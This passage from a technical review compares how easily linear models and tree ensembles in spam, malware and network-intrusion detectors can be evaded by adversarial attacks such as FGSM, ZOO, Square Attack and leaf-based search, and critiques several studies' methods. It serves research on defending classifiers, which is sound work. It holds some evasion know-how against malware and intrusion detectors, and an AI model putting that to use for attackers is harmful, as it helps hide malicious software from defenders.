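To test the penalties, the team trained linear SVMs to detect spam from the presence of 200 words and malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. The attacker could add or remove words in the emails but could only add keywords to the PDFs, since removing them might break the file. On both tasks, the SVM trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. Each training set had only 500 examples, half of them malicious.

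The PDF results also showed that more even weights, as measured by E, do not always make a classifier harder to evade. An SVM with a mixture of the L1 and largest-weight penalties had less even weights than the standard SVM but was harder to evade. E includes the weights on keywords that count towards "malicious", even though a large weight on such a keyword does not help an attacker who can only add keywords.

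### Spreading the weight in practice

The idea of limiting any single feature's influence is older than this theory. Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned against giving one feature too much weight, partly because features can fail or change after training, and designed a game-theoretic training method to prevent this. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed ways to spread a linear classifier's weight more evenly so that a spammer would have to alter more words.

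*Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) explains one of those methods, called averaging. It trains several linear classifiers on the same emails, each using a random subset of the words, and averages their weights. A classifier trained without the most informative words puts more weight on others. If half the classifiers lack the word "lottery" and the other half give it a weight of 4, its average weight is 2. The result is still a single linear classifier, so it runs as fast as before, though it may be less accurate on unaltered emails.

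Demontis and colleagues compared a similar averaging method with a stricter method, Sec-SVM, on the Android malware detector Drebin. The averaging method combined 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 80% of the examples and half the features. Sec-SVM trains one linear SVM but sets an upper and a lower limit on every weight. They trained each detector on 30,000 apps with 10,000 yes-or-no features, repeated the experiment ten times, and compared detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

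The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 with averaging and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Changing one feature could therefore lower the standard SVM's score five times as much as Sec-SVM's. Against an attacker who knew the whole model, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Without an attack, averaging detected the most malware (more than 96%), and Sec-SVM detected only slightly less.

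Sec-SVM also forced the attacker to make a different kind of change. Against the standard SVM, the most useful changes were mostly additions, such as requesting a permission that is rare in malware. This is easy because an unused permission does not affect how the app works. Against Sec-SVM, the attacker mostly had to remove suspicious features, such as a call that looks up the phone's network operator. Removing a call means hiding it in encrypted code, where one mistake can stop the app from running. The count of fifteen changes may therefore understate how much harder evasion became.

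The experiment included no trees, so it does not show whether Sec-SVM is harder to evade than a tree ensemble on the same apps. The attacks also changed as few features as possible, and even weights help most against attacks of that kind. Drebin's features are yes-or-no, so an attacker cannot make the tiny changes that defeated the linear model in the example with 101 features. A detector that uses continuous measurements, such as the timing and size of network packets, might not have that protection.

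Evenly distributed weights could not protect Drebin from an attacker who made enough changes. When Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who copied the features common in benign apps, the altered malware eventually had almost the same features as those apps. No classifier, whether it uses weights or trees, can reliably separate two groups with the same features.

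## Why do some attacks make trees look safer than they are?

Many attacks measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in the input. These attacks can fail on a tree because the changes cross no threshold, even when a slightly larger change would fool the tree.

### Zero gradient almost everywhere

A tree's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each feature, is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so it has more jumps, but its output is still constant between them. Even a model with 1,000 trees has a gradient of zero at almost every input.

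In the eight-file example from the section on trees, the tree labels a file malicious if feature A is above 0.50. File 7 has A = 0.53 and B = 0.90, so lowering A by 0.03 evades the tree. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.05 could make this change, but some attacks will not find it.

### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on logistic regression, changes each feature in a single step whose direction is set by the sign of that feature's gradient. For file 7, both gradients are zero, so FGSM leaves the file unchanged. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls back any feature that goes over the budget. On a tree, each of these steps is also zero, so a larger budget doesn't help.

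### Estimating the gradient from queries

A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed an attack on neural networks that raises and lowers one feature by a small amount h and compares the two outputs:

estimated slope = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) then adjusts that feature and moves to another. The researchers set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments.

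With file 7, ZOO would query the tree at A = 0.5301 and A = 0.5299. The tree classifies both as malicious, so the estimated slope is zero. With h = 0.04, ZOO would query at 0.57 and 0.49, on opposite sides of the threshold. If the tree outputs 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, the estimated slope is 1 / 0.08 = 12.5, and the attacker learns to lower A.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks, also uses 0.0001 as ZOO's default step. Changing the step can make a large difference. In one demonstration with a step of 0.25, ZOO cut a ten-tree random forest's accuracy on 200 handwritten digits from 59.5% to 35.0%. The forest was already inaccurate because it had only 200 training images, but the attack clearly found some of its thresholds.

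### Random search

Square Attack picks a random group of features, moves them to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the model's score moves in the right direction. It does not estimate slopes. On images, the group is a square patch of pixels, which gives the attack its name.

With a budget of 0.05, the largest allowed move changes file 7's A to either 0.58 or 0.48, and 0.48 evades the tree, so a few tries should be enough. Moves this large are much more likely to cross a threshold than ZOO's smaller probes.

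The attack still relies on changes in the score to guide its search. In a single tree, most moves may leave the score unchanged, and the search is then little better than guessing. In an ensemble, a large move usually crosses thresholds in at least some of the trees, so the change in score shows whether the move helped.

### Searching along the boundary with labels only

Label-only attacks usually start from an input that the model labels benign and move it towards the malicious original. Suppose the attacker starts from file 3, a benign file with A = 0.48 and B = 0.20. The attacker repeatedly halves the line between files 3 and 7 and finds that the label changes at A = 0.50 and B = 0.48.

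The attack must then move the input closer to file 7 while keeping the benign label. The Boundary attack tries random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring the input closer. HopSkipJump makes many small random changes to the boundary point and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads to the benign side. Either attack can gradually return B to 0.90, leaving only the small change to A. Both work on a tree because tiny changes at the boundary alter the label, even though the output is flat elsewhere.

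*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that searches over directions instead. For each direction, it measures how far the input must move before its label changes. For file 7, the distance is 0.03 if only A decreases and 0.042 if the file moves diagonally, changing B as much as A. This distance changes smoothly with direction, so the attacker can estimate the slope of the distance even though the label gives no slope. The attack fooled a boosted tree model with changes too small to notice, using at most 30,000 queries.

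An attack that searches along a tree's staircase boundary for the smallest change can get stuck at a corner. Suppose a tree labels a file benign if A is at least 0.4, or if A and B are both at least 0.3. A malicious file has A = 0 and B = 0. The smallest L1 change that makes the tree label it benign is 0.4, which raises A alone. A search that reaches the corner at A = 0.3 and B = 0.3 has a change of 0.6. To follow the boundary from there to the best point, it must first pass through A = 0.4 and B = 0.3, where the change is 0.7. An attack that accepts only improvements therefore stops at 0.6, even though a change of 0.4 is enough.

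### Searching by leaf

An attacker who knows the thresholds can jump past such corners. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Their attack works as follows:

1. Start from an input that the model already misclassifies, and list its leaves.
2. Find the trees whose thresholds stop the input from moving closer to the original.
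3. For each of those trees, try every other leaf that is compatible with the leaves of the remaining trees.
4. Calculate the smallest change that would reach each new combination, and discard combinations that the model classifies correctly.
5. Move to the closest remaining combination and repeat until none is closer than the current one.

Switching leaves can change several features at once, which matters because a leaf's box often limits several features. A simpler version that changed one feature at a time got stuck more often. On handwritten digits, its average L2 change was 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-based search.

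The table gives the average L-infinity change that several attacks needed to fool ordinary boosted models. Sign-OPT is a successor to the attack of Cheng and colleagues, and Cube is a random search similar to Square Attack. The last column comes from exact integer programming.

| Dataset | Sign-OPT (labels only) | HopSkipJump (labels only) | Cube (random search) | Leaf-based search | True minimum |
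|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| Digits, all ten | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Web spam | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |

HopSkipJump's changes were within about 15% of the true minimum on the breast-cancer data, but eight times too large on the ten digits and almost thirty times too large on web spam, so no fixed correction would turn its results into true distances. The leaf-based search was never off by more than a factor of about 2.2 on the nine datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested with ordinary boosted models. On the ten digits, it took 0.24 seconds per image. The exact method took more than six minutes per image, and the researchers ran it on only 50 images there instead of 500.

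### Nine intrusion detectors

A 2024 study of network intrusion detection shows how much the choice of attack can matter. The researchers trained nine detectors on NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network connections labelled as normal or malicious. They converted each connection into 121 features scaled from 0 to 1 and let the attacks change any of them.

PGD needs gradients, so it was used only on logistic regression and a neural network. On 1,000 test examples, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy to 0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.15 and the neural network's to 0% at 0.18.

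ZOO was also highly effective against these two models but failed against the single tree and the random forest. The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump each succeeded more than 86% of the time on eight of the nine detectors, all but an SVM with a curved boundary. Those eight included every tree-based detector, so testing with ZOO alone would wrongly make trees look far safer than logistic regression.

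The researchers suggest that ZOO had limited success because it favors small changes. The flat output of trees is probably another reason. The researchers do not list the step size among the settings they changed, so ZOO probably used the default of 0.0001, and a step that small would almost never cross a threshold on a yes-or-no feature.

Flat output may also explain ZOO's more surprising failure against a linear SVM. An SVM's underlying score has a slope, but scikit-learn's standard SVM does not return probabilities by default. If ZOO received only labels, it would have found no slope.

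The Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks search for small changes to the input but set no fixed limit on their size, so a successful attack can involve a much larger change on one model than on another. We therefore can't conclude from the 86% success rate that trees and logistic regression are equally fragile.

### When a larger budget makes an attack worse

The same study crafted altered inputs against a logistic regression, then used them to attack the nine detectors. Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 had little effect on most results, but the attack's success rate against the single tree fell from 81.8% to 46.9%. The researchers suggest that the altered inputs may have become too specific to the logistic regression.

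The larger changes may instead have moved some inputs past the benign leaf and into another malicious one, though this is an inference from how trees work. Suppose a tree labels a connection benign only when one feature is between 0.15 and 0.45. If a malicious connection has a value of 0.50, lowering it by 0.3 gives 0.20, which is benign, but lowering it by 0.4 gives 0.10, which is malicious again. This cannot happen with logistic regression, where moving further in a direction that lowers the score always lowers it more.

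Whichever explanation is right, the tree did not become harder to evade. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can still make the changes that worked at 0.3, so the best possible attack would have succeeded on at least 81.8% of the same inputs. If an attack's success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably missing some evasions.

### One model, two very different scores

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested random forests and XGBoost, a popular kind of boosted tree model, on four security datasets. One covers phishing websites and the other three cover network traffic. They summarise each result with a robustness index, which is the model's average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a maximum:

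RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack with an L-infinity budget of ε. The maximum budget is 0.3 standard deviations of each feature, and the average is estimated from ten budgets. A model that stays 98% accurate at every budget has an index of 0.98, while one whose accuracy falls linearly from 98% to zero has an index of 0.49.

| Dataset | Model | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
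|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

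XGBoost was 98.1% accurate on the phishing data before any attack, so its index of 0.980 under ZOO means the attack had almost no effect. Square Attack lowered the index to 0.362 with 150 queries per input, while ZOO had 980 at each budget. The gap remained stable when Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiments with five random seeds. On every dataset, XGBoost's index was on average 0.53 to 0.58 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack.

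The choice of attack also changes which model looks safer. XGBoost beats the random forest on all four datasets under ZOO but on only one under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a neural network with FGSM, and it had an index of 0.610 on the phishing data. XGBoost looks much more robust than that network under ZOO and much less robust under Square Attack. They didn't test logistic regression, but its ranking against XGBoost could easily depend on the attack in the same way.

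They then checked whether ZOO needed more queries. On the phishing data, probing 100% of the features instead of 12% left XGBoost's index at 0.970, and taking 200 steps instead of 20 left it at 0.920. They conclude that the failure comes from the flat output and not from a lack of queries. The tests are convincing about the number of probes, but they did not vary the length of each probe. A longer probe might have crossed more thresholds, as in the demonstration with a step of 0.25.

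ZOO was more effective against the random forest than against XGBoost here. In the nine-detector study, it failed against the forest and partly worked against XGBoost. Tree depth may matter more than the smoother boundary that Rajhans and Khawarev suggest forests get from averaging, since a forest's output is still made of flat pieces. On the phishing data, their forest's trees could have 12 levels and XGBoost's only six, which allows 64 times as many leaves per tree. The two studies also used different versions of ZOO, so neither result is a reliable guide to which kind of ensemble resists it.

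Poor attack settings can also make models with gradients look safer than they are. On UNSW-NB15, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 reduced the neural network's index only to 0.761, while the supposedly weaker FGSM reduced it to 0.713. Ten steps of that size can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.1, PGD reduced the index to 0.674.

The attacks in this study could also produce records that no real website or network connection would have. The low scores under Square Attack therefore measure the models' weakness to numerical changes, and real attackers might succeed less often.

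### An attack designed for tables

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) designed a label-only attack for data that mixes numbers and categories. The attack focuses on the most influential features and switches categories only to other valid values. On a credit-approval dataset, it succeeded against 97.43% of inputs for logistic regression and 95.73% for a decision tree. They also quote results for an earlier black-box attack, which succeeded 59.54% of the time against logistic regression but only 32.37% against a tree.

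The gap shrank from 27 percentage points to less than two. The newer models were different and were 8 to 10 points less accurate before the attack, so the attack may not account for the whole difference. Success rates this close to 100% also can't show which model can be fooled with a smaller change. But they suggest that the tree's advantage in the earlier results came largely from the attack.

### How to compare the two models fairly

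A successful attack puts an upper limit on the evasion distance, but a failed one proves nothing unless the method is exact.

Even running the same attack on both models can rank their robustness incorrectly. Suppose the true evasion distance is 0.014 for a boosted model and 0.05 for a logistic regression, so the boosted model is easier to evade. If HopSkipJump overestimates the boosted model's distance as much as it did on the ten digits, its estimate will be 0.117. Its estimate for the logistic regression should be close to 0.05, because that model's flat boundary has no corners where the attack can get stuck. The logistic regression would then look more fragile than the boosted model.

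A fair comparison uses the strongest suitable attack on each model. That means the exact formula for logistic regression under a simple distance limit, and a scan of every leaf for a single tree. For an ensemble, it means exact integer programming if that finishes in time, and otherwise a leaf-based search alongside other attacks such as Square Attack. No single backup attack is always best. On UNSW-NB15, for example, ZOO damaged the random forest more than HopSkipJump did. When a researcher runs several attacks, each input's score should be the smallest successful change that any of them found.

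Everything else should be the same for both models, including the test inputs, the distance measure, the features the attacker can change and the false-positive rate.

If the best attack on an ensemble finds a smaller change than the exact distance for logistic regression, the ensemble is more fragile on that input. If the attack finds only larger changes, a smaller one may still exist, so the comparison is unresolved. Researchers can then use verification methods, which prove that no change below a certain size will work. If that proven limit is above the logistic regression's distance, the ensemble is harder to evade on that input.

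A researcher may instead want to test the models against an outside attacker with limited access. Both models should then allow the same number of queries and return the same kind of information per query, but the attacker should be free to choose the best method for each model. A tree's resistance to ZOO offers little protection if the attacker can switch to Square Attack, which uses the same scores.

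## Why do intrusion-detection studies reach opposite conclusions?

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in network traffic, usually by summarising each connection, or flow, as a row of features such as its duration and packet count. Researchers who have tried to evade them give contradictory advice. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) advised against decision trees. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) advised against random forests and recommended a neural network. Zaro found tree ensembles safer than small neural networks.

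Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which features the attacker could change, how far each feature could move, and whether the attack was designed for the model it was used against. In two experiments, a forest may also have labelled almost every altered flow benign, which made its performance appear to collapse on one dataset and stay stable on the other.

### A decision tree that almost any change could evade

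Alhajjar and colleagues trained 11 models on each of two public datasets. NSL-KDD is a revised version of a 1999 dataset, and its normal traffic no longer resembles that of modern networks. UNSW-NB15 is more recent and contains subtler attacks.

The attacker could change only features that could be altered without breaking the traffic, so it could not switch the protocol, for example. This left 29 of about 120 features in NSL-KDD and 23 of 196 in UNSW-NB15. In NSL-KDD the attacker could raise values but not lower them, because adding empty packets is easy while removing data might ruin the attack. The size of a change was limited only by the feature's range, since nobody inspects network records by eye as they might an image.

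The team altered records in four ways. A genetic algorithm and a particle swarm both create many variants of a record and build on the ones that score best. A generative adversarial network trains one neural network to alter records and another to evaluate them. The baseline method tried 250 random changes to each record and kept the best.

The team scored the variants by averaging the probabilities from four of the 11 models: the decision tree, an SVM, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes. Logistic regression was not among the four.

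The table gives evasion rates for six of the models, with the range across the four methods. Bagged trees are like a random forest, except that each split normally considers every feature. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) classifies by a weighted sum, as logistic regression does, but calculates its weights from the class averages and the spread of the data.

| Model | NSL-KDD, no attack | NSL-KDD, attacked | UNSW-NB15, no attack | UNSW-NB15, attacked |
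|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 46.9% | 91.1–92.6% | 0.1% | 95.4–100% |
| Bagged trees | 28.8% | 41.6–61.6% | 2.9% | 97.8–99.7% |
| Boosted trees | 32.0% | 1.0–66.0% | 0.6% | 98.1–99.7% |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 34.0–85.9% | 0.6% | 9.6–46.0% |
| Logistic regression | 37.6% | 14.2–36.6% | 2.5% | 71.5–91.3% |
| LDA | 39.7% | 55.2–100.0% | 0.2% | 7.2–85.7% |

The single tree did worse than logistic regression on both datasets, but on UNSW-NB15 logistic regression did far worse than the random forest. So even within this study, the answer depends on which tree-based model is compared with logistic regression.

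### How an attack can lower the evasion rate

Logistic regression's evasion rate on NSL-KDD fell from 37.57% to 14.19% under the particle swarm attack. An attack designed for logistic regression could not lower the rate, because the attacker can always send a record unchanged, and 37.57% of the unchanged records already evaded detection. The swarm changed records to score as more benign on the four scoring models, and these changes often moved logistic regression's weighted sum toward the malicious class.

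Under these limits, the best attack on logistic regression would therefore succeed at least 37.57% of the time, and perhaps much more often. In the nine-detector study from the previous section, an attack designed for logistic regression cut the model's accuracy to 0% on the same dataset, although that attacker could change every feature.

The tree had the opposite problem, because it was one of the four models whose average probability guided the attacks. A tree's probability can jump from near 0 to near 1 at a single threshold, which raises that average by almost 0.25, so a search for a higher average will tend to find such jumps. Alhajjar and colleagues also attribute part of the result to the overlap between the models that guided the attacks and the models tested, and their figures support this. On NSL-KDD, the genetic algorithm's average evasion rate was 87% against the four guiding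 models and 54% against the other seven. On UNSW-NB15, the averages were 85% and 67%.

The overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because LDA was not a scoring model either and the swarm evaded it 99.99% of the time on NSL-KDD. LDA's boundary is also linear, so linearity did not protect logistic regression, and the two models' weights must have differed. Logistic regression software usually penalises large weights and LDA normally doesn't, so LDA may have put a lot of weight on features that the attacker could raise.

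The tree was also probably very small. Its settings allowed only splits that reduced the tree's overall entropy by at least 0.1 bits. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are and cannot exceed 1 bit with two classes, so the tree could have had at most ten splits. It probably had fewer, because the first split usually removes much of the entropy.

A tree that small would explain why all four methods did about equally well against it. If one or two thresholds on features the attacker can change decide most cases, any method that raises those features far enough will succeed, even random search. This is an inference from the settings, but it suggests the result is a poor guide to larger trees. Alhajjar and colleagues also did not tune any of the models and compared them only on malicious records, so the models' false-positive rates may have differed too.

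### Forests that an exact search could not evade

Zaro used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of traffic from a test network. He removed addresses, port numbers, timestamps and duplicate flows, then trained a forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees. At its cutoff, each model had a false-positive rate of about 1%.

The attacker controlled what its own computer sent and when, but not how the victim's server replied. It could therefore change 42 of the 82 features, including the flow's duration and the sizes and timing of outgoing packets. The server's packets, the protocol fields and the TCP flags, which signal events such as the start or end of a connection, stayed fixed.

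Zaro measured changes on a logarithmic scale, so the budget limited the factor by which a feature could grow or shrink. At a budget of 0.2, a typical feature could grow by a factor of 1.9. At 0.5, it could grow by a factor of five, which Zaro regarded as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

The attacker could hide almost no attack flows from either ensemble at a budget of 0.2 (see the section on trees). Even at 0.5, exact search proved that the forest would detect at least 98.8% of the tested flows and XGBoost at least 99.3%. The search found only 55 successful evasions across all its runs.

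Invalid records don't seem to explain the result. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows contained inconsistent values, such as a bytes-per-second figure that no longer equalled bytes divided by duration. Zaro repeated most of the attacks, recalculating these values after every step. The forest's detection rate under the strongest black-box attack was 99.7% at a budget of 0.5, compared with 99.8% without the recalculation.

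Zaro suggests that many of the ensembles' splits use features the attacker cannot change. One could test this by counting the splits on each feature, or by repeating the exact search with all 82 features open to change. If the explanation is right, the repeated search should find many more evasions.

The same restrictions did not protect every model. At a budget of 0.5, a black-box attack cut detection to 18.7% for one neural network and 66.7% for another. Zaro did not test logistic regression, which might also have failed at that budget because it adds up many small changes, as neural networks do. Alternatively, the weights on its 40 fixed features might have kept its score high enough for detection. The study shows that tree ensembles can resist a restricted attacker, but not that they do so better than logistic regression.

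The proofs also cover only altered versions of attacks that resemble the training data, so an attacker who cannot disguise a known attack may have more success with a new one. When Zaro left an entire family of attacks out of training, the forest detected on average 76.2% of that family's flows and XGBoost detected 40.2%.

### A forest that failed after tiny changes

Raj and colleagues trained their models on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million network flows. Nack, McKenzie and Bastian (*ACI-IoT-2023*, 2024) collected it over five days from a setup that imitated a home full of connected devices. The models had to label each flow as benign or as one of 11 kinds of attack.

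Raj and colleagues used the FGSM and PGD attacks. Neither works directly on a forest, so they crafted the changes against a neural network and then gave the altered flows to the forest. They attacked the network itself with full knowledge of it. They call it a convolutional neural network (CNN), although its six hidden layers are fully connected.

Each feature was rescaled by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An attack with a budget of 0.01 could therefore change every feature by up to a hundredth of its standard deviation. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

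| Budget | Forest, FGSM | Forest, PGD | Neural network, FGSM | Neural network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 85.4% |
| 0.05 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 56.1% | 45.3% |
| 0.1 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 49.5% | 28.7% |

The forest's collapse is real in the sense that these altered flows did fool it, even though the attack was not designed for it.

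Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labelled every flow benign would have 26.9% accuracy, almost exactly what the forest scored under attack. That model's weighted F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and averages them over the classes, would be 0.114. The forest's was 0.116 at the smallest FGSM budget. The forest therefore probably labelled nearly everything benign, which would mean that almost every attack evaded it. The match doesn't prove this, and Raj and colleagues also write that the forest failed on benign traffic, which fits this explanation poorly.

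### Timestamps and flow IDs

Zaro also tested his forest against FGSM perturbations crafted on a neural network, and it still detected 100.0% of the altered attack flows at a budget of 0.5. In the ACI-IoT study, the forest's performance collapsed under the same kind of attack at a budget of 0.01.

One likely reason is the choice of features. The 30 features in the ACI-IoT study included each flow's ID, its port numbers and the time it was recorded, all of which Zaro had removed. The Army Cyber Institute's *ACI IoT Network Traffic Dataset 2023* comes with timesheets for the attacks, which suggests they ran in known periods. Raj and colleagues split the flows at random into training and test sets, so flows from the same period would appear in both. A forest could then become almost perfectly accurate by learning when each attack took place.

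A forest that relies on timestamps would be easy to fool. If the flows were spread evenly over five days, the timestamp's standard deviation would be about 35 hours. A budget of 0.01 standard deviations would then shift it by about 21 minutes, which could move a flow out of a short attack period. A real attacker would gain nothing from this, because the detector records the time itself. A forest that had memorised when past attacks happened would also be useless on new traffic.

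Flow IDs may cause the same problem. The researchers replaced each ID with a whole number, which gives the IDs a meaningless order. With 500,000 IDs numbered in sequence, a budget of 0.01 would shift an ID by more than 1,400 places.

The two budgets also use different scales, so the smaller number can allow a much larger change. Suppose most flows last 0.1 seconds but a few last for hours, so that the standard deviation is 1,000 seconds. In the ACI-IoT study, a budget of 0.01 would let the attacker change the duration of any flow by 10 seconds, a hundred times the typical duration. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, a budget of 0.2 would let the attacker roughly double the duration of a typical flow.

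Raj and colleagues could test these explanations by retraining the forest without IDs, ports and timestamps and repeating the attack. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence against forests in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks would produce broken network packets, and they did not test logistic regression.

### A forest stuck at 80.49%

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi included logistic regression in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*. They used the original CICIDS2017 data with 78 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker could change features as long as the values stayed non-negative and within the range of the training data, and certain relationships between features and TCP flags remained valid.

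The researchers crafted the FGSM and PGD perturbations against a separate neural network, then applied them to 20,000 flows. They tried HopSkipJump and ZOO on 1,000 flows. The table gives accuracy.

| Attack | Budget | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20,000 flows) | – | 99.87% | 96.10% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 80.49% | 83.08% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 80.49% | 74.37% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 80.49% | 61.49% |
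| PGD | 0.01 | 80.49% | 82.22% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 80.49% | 75.44% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 80.49% | 69.97% |
| None (1,000 flows) | – | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.03 | 81.7% | 90.9% |
| ZOO | 0.03 | 94.9% | 95.5% |

Logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the forest at a budget of 0.01 and less accurate at the larger ones. It also did better than the forest under HopSkipJump, and no ZOO attack succeeded against it. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi nevertheless describe the forest as consistently robust, mainly because its accuracy stayed at about 80% as the budget grew.

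Identical accuracy under six different attack settings is suspicious. Most flows in this dataset are benign (84% in the cleaned version that Zaro used), so a forest that labelled every altered flow benign would score roughly 80% while missing every attack. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi suggest instead that some flows are always vulnerable and the rest are robust. Both explanations could be true if the vulnerable flows are the malicious ones.

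Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They tested the same forest on a 2018 dataset in which about 72.6% of flows were benign. The forest was 72.05% accurate before the attack and at least 72.04% accurate after it. A detector that labels every flow benign would be about 72.6% accurate, and no attack could lower that figure by hiding malicious flows, because the detector already misses them all. The detection rate for malicious flows would show whether the forest was behaving this way.

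If this reading is right, the forests in the ACI-IoT and CICIDS2017 studies may have failed in the same way, even though Raj and colleagues called their result catastrophic and Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi called theirs stable. A forest that labels everything benign is about 27% accurate on data that is 27% benign and about 80% accurate on data that is 80% benign.

The logistic regression results are also hard to interpret. None of the attacks used the model's own weights, so its true accuracy at each budget is probably lower. HopSkipJump and ZOO each ran for only ten rounds, and ZOO worked on four features at a time. If around 80% of the flows were benign, missed attacks alone can't explain the fall to 61.49% accuracy under FGSM, and some benign flows must have raised false alarms. False alarms don't help an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

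### Changing packets instead of features

In these experiments, the researchers edited rows of features directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead altered the traffic itself and then recalculated the features. Their attacker could delay packets and insert extra ones, both within limits. The attacker knew which features the detector used but did not know the type of model or see its output.

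They replayed the altered traffic on test networks to check that the attacks still worked. In one case, malicious software called Mirai found eight open devices when it scanned a network, and its altered version still found all eight.

The table compares logistic regression with a single decision tree. The percentages cover only malicious traffic that the detector caught before the changes. Botnet traffic comes from computers that an attacker controls, and a denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic.

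| Features calculated from | Attack traffic | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | Botnet | 54.7% | 60.4% |
| Packets | Denial of service | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| Whole flows | Botnet | 40.7% | 30.8% |
| Whole flows | Denial of service | 36.8% | 35.6% |

The tree was clearly easier to evade in one case and logistic regression in another, and the models were almost tied in the other two. Under an older attack with full knowledge of the detector, the gap between them was less than three percentage points in all four cases.

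The two models may perform so similarly because one change to a packet affects many features at once. Delaying a packet alters the average gap between packets, the longest gap, the duration and the packet rate. An attacker therefore cannot easily push only one feature just past a tree's threshold, or move every feature in the worst direction for logistic regression.

The comparison may slightly favour the tree. A larger share of its alerts were false alarms in all four cases (e.g. 24% against 4% for denial-of-service traffic with packet features), which suggests that it labelled traffic malicious more readily. Han and colleagues also used heuristic attacks, so stronger attacks might still reveal a difference between the two models. But neither model has a consistent advantage in this comparison, which is the most realistic of the direct ones.

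### How much do the changeable features matter?

Preventing the attacker from changing a feature can only weaken the best attack or leave it unchanged. How much this helps depends on whether the model relies on that feature, and the number of changeable features is a poor guide to whether the model relies on them. Alhajjar and colleagues let the attacker change only 12% of the features in UNSW-NB15, yet at least one attack method evaded the single tree every time. Zaro allowed changes to 51% of the features, and almost no attacks evaded his ensembles.

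The size of the changes explains part of this contrast, since Alhajjar and colleagues let features rise to the top of their range, while Zaro limited a typical feature to roughly double its original value. The models' dependence on a few features may explain more. On UNSW-NB15, attacks evaded the bagged trees at least 97.8% of the time but the random forest at most 46.0%. The two models differ mainly in that the forest chooses features at random at each split, which forces its trees to use more of them. Because the attacker could change only 23 features, many of the forest's splits would then depend on features the attacker couldn't change.

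This fits Zaro's explanation, but the evidence is mixed. The two ensembles may also have had different numbers of trees. On NSL-KDD, the strongest attack on the forest succeeded 85.9% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest attack on the bagged trees.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of vulnerable features more directly, on a neural-network detector called Kitsune. They removed the 20% of features that their attack could manipulate most easily and retrained the detector. This reduced evasion more than their version of adversarial training, which retrained the detector on altered inputs with correct labels.

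The table summarises the five studies.

| Study | Data | Changeable features | Attack | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
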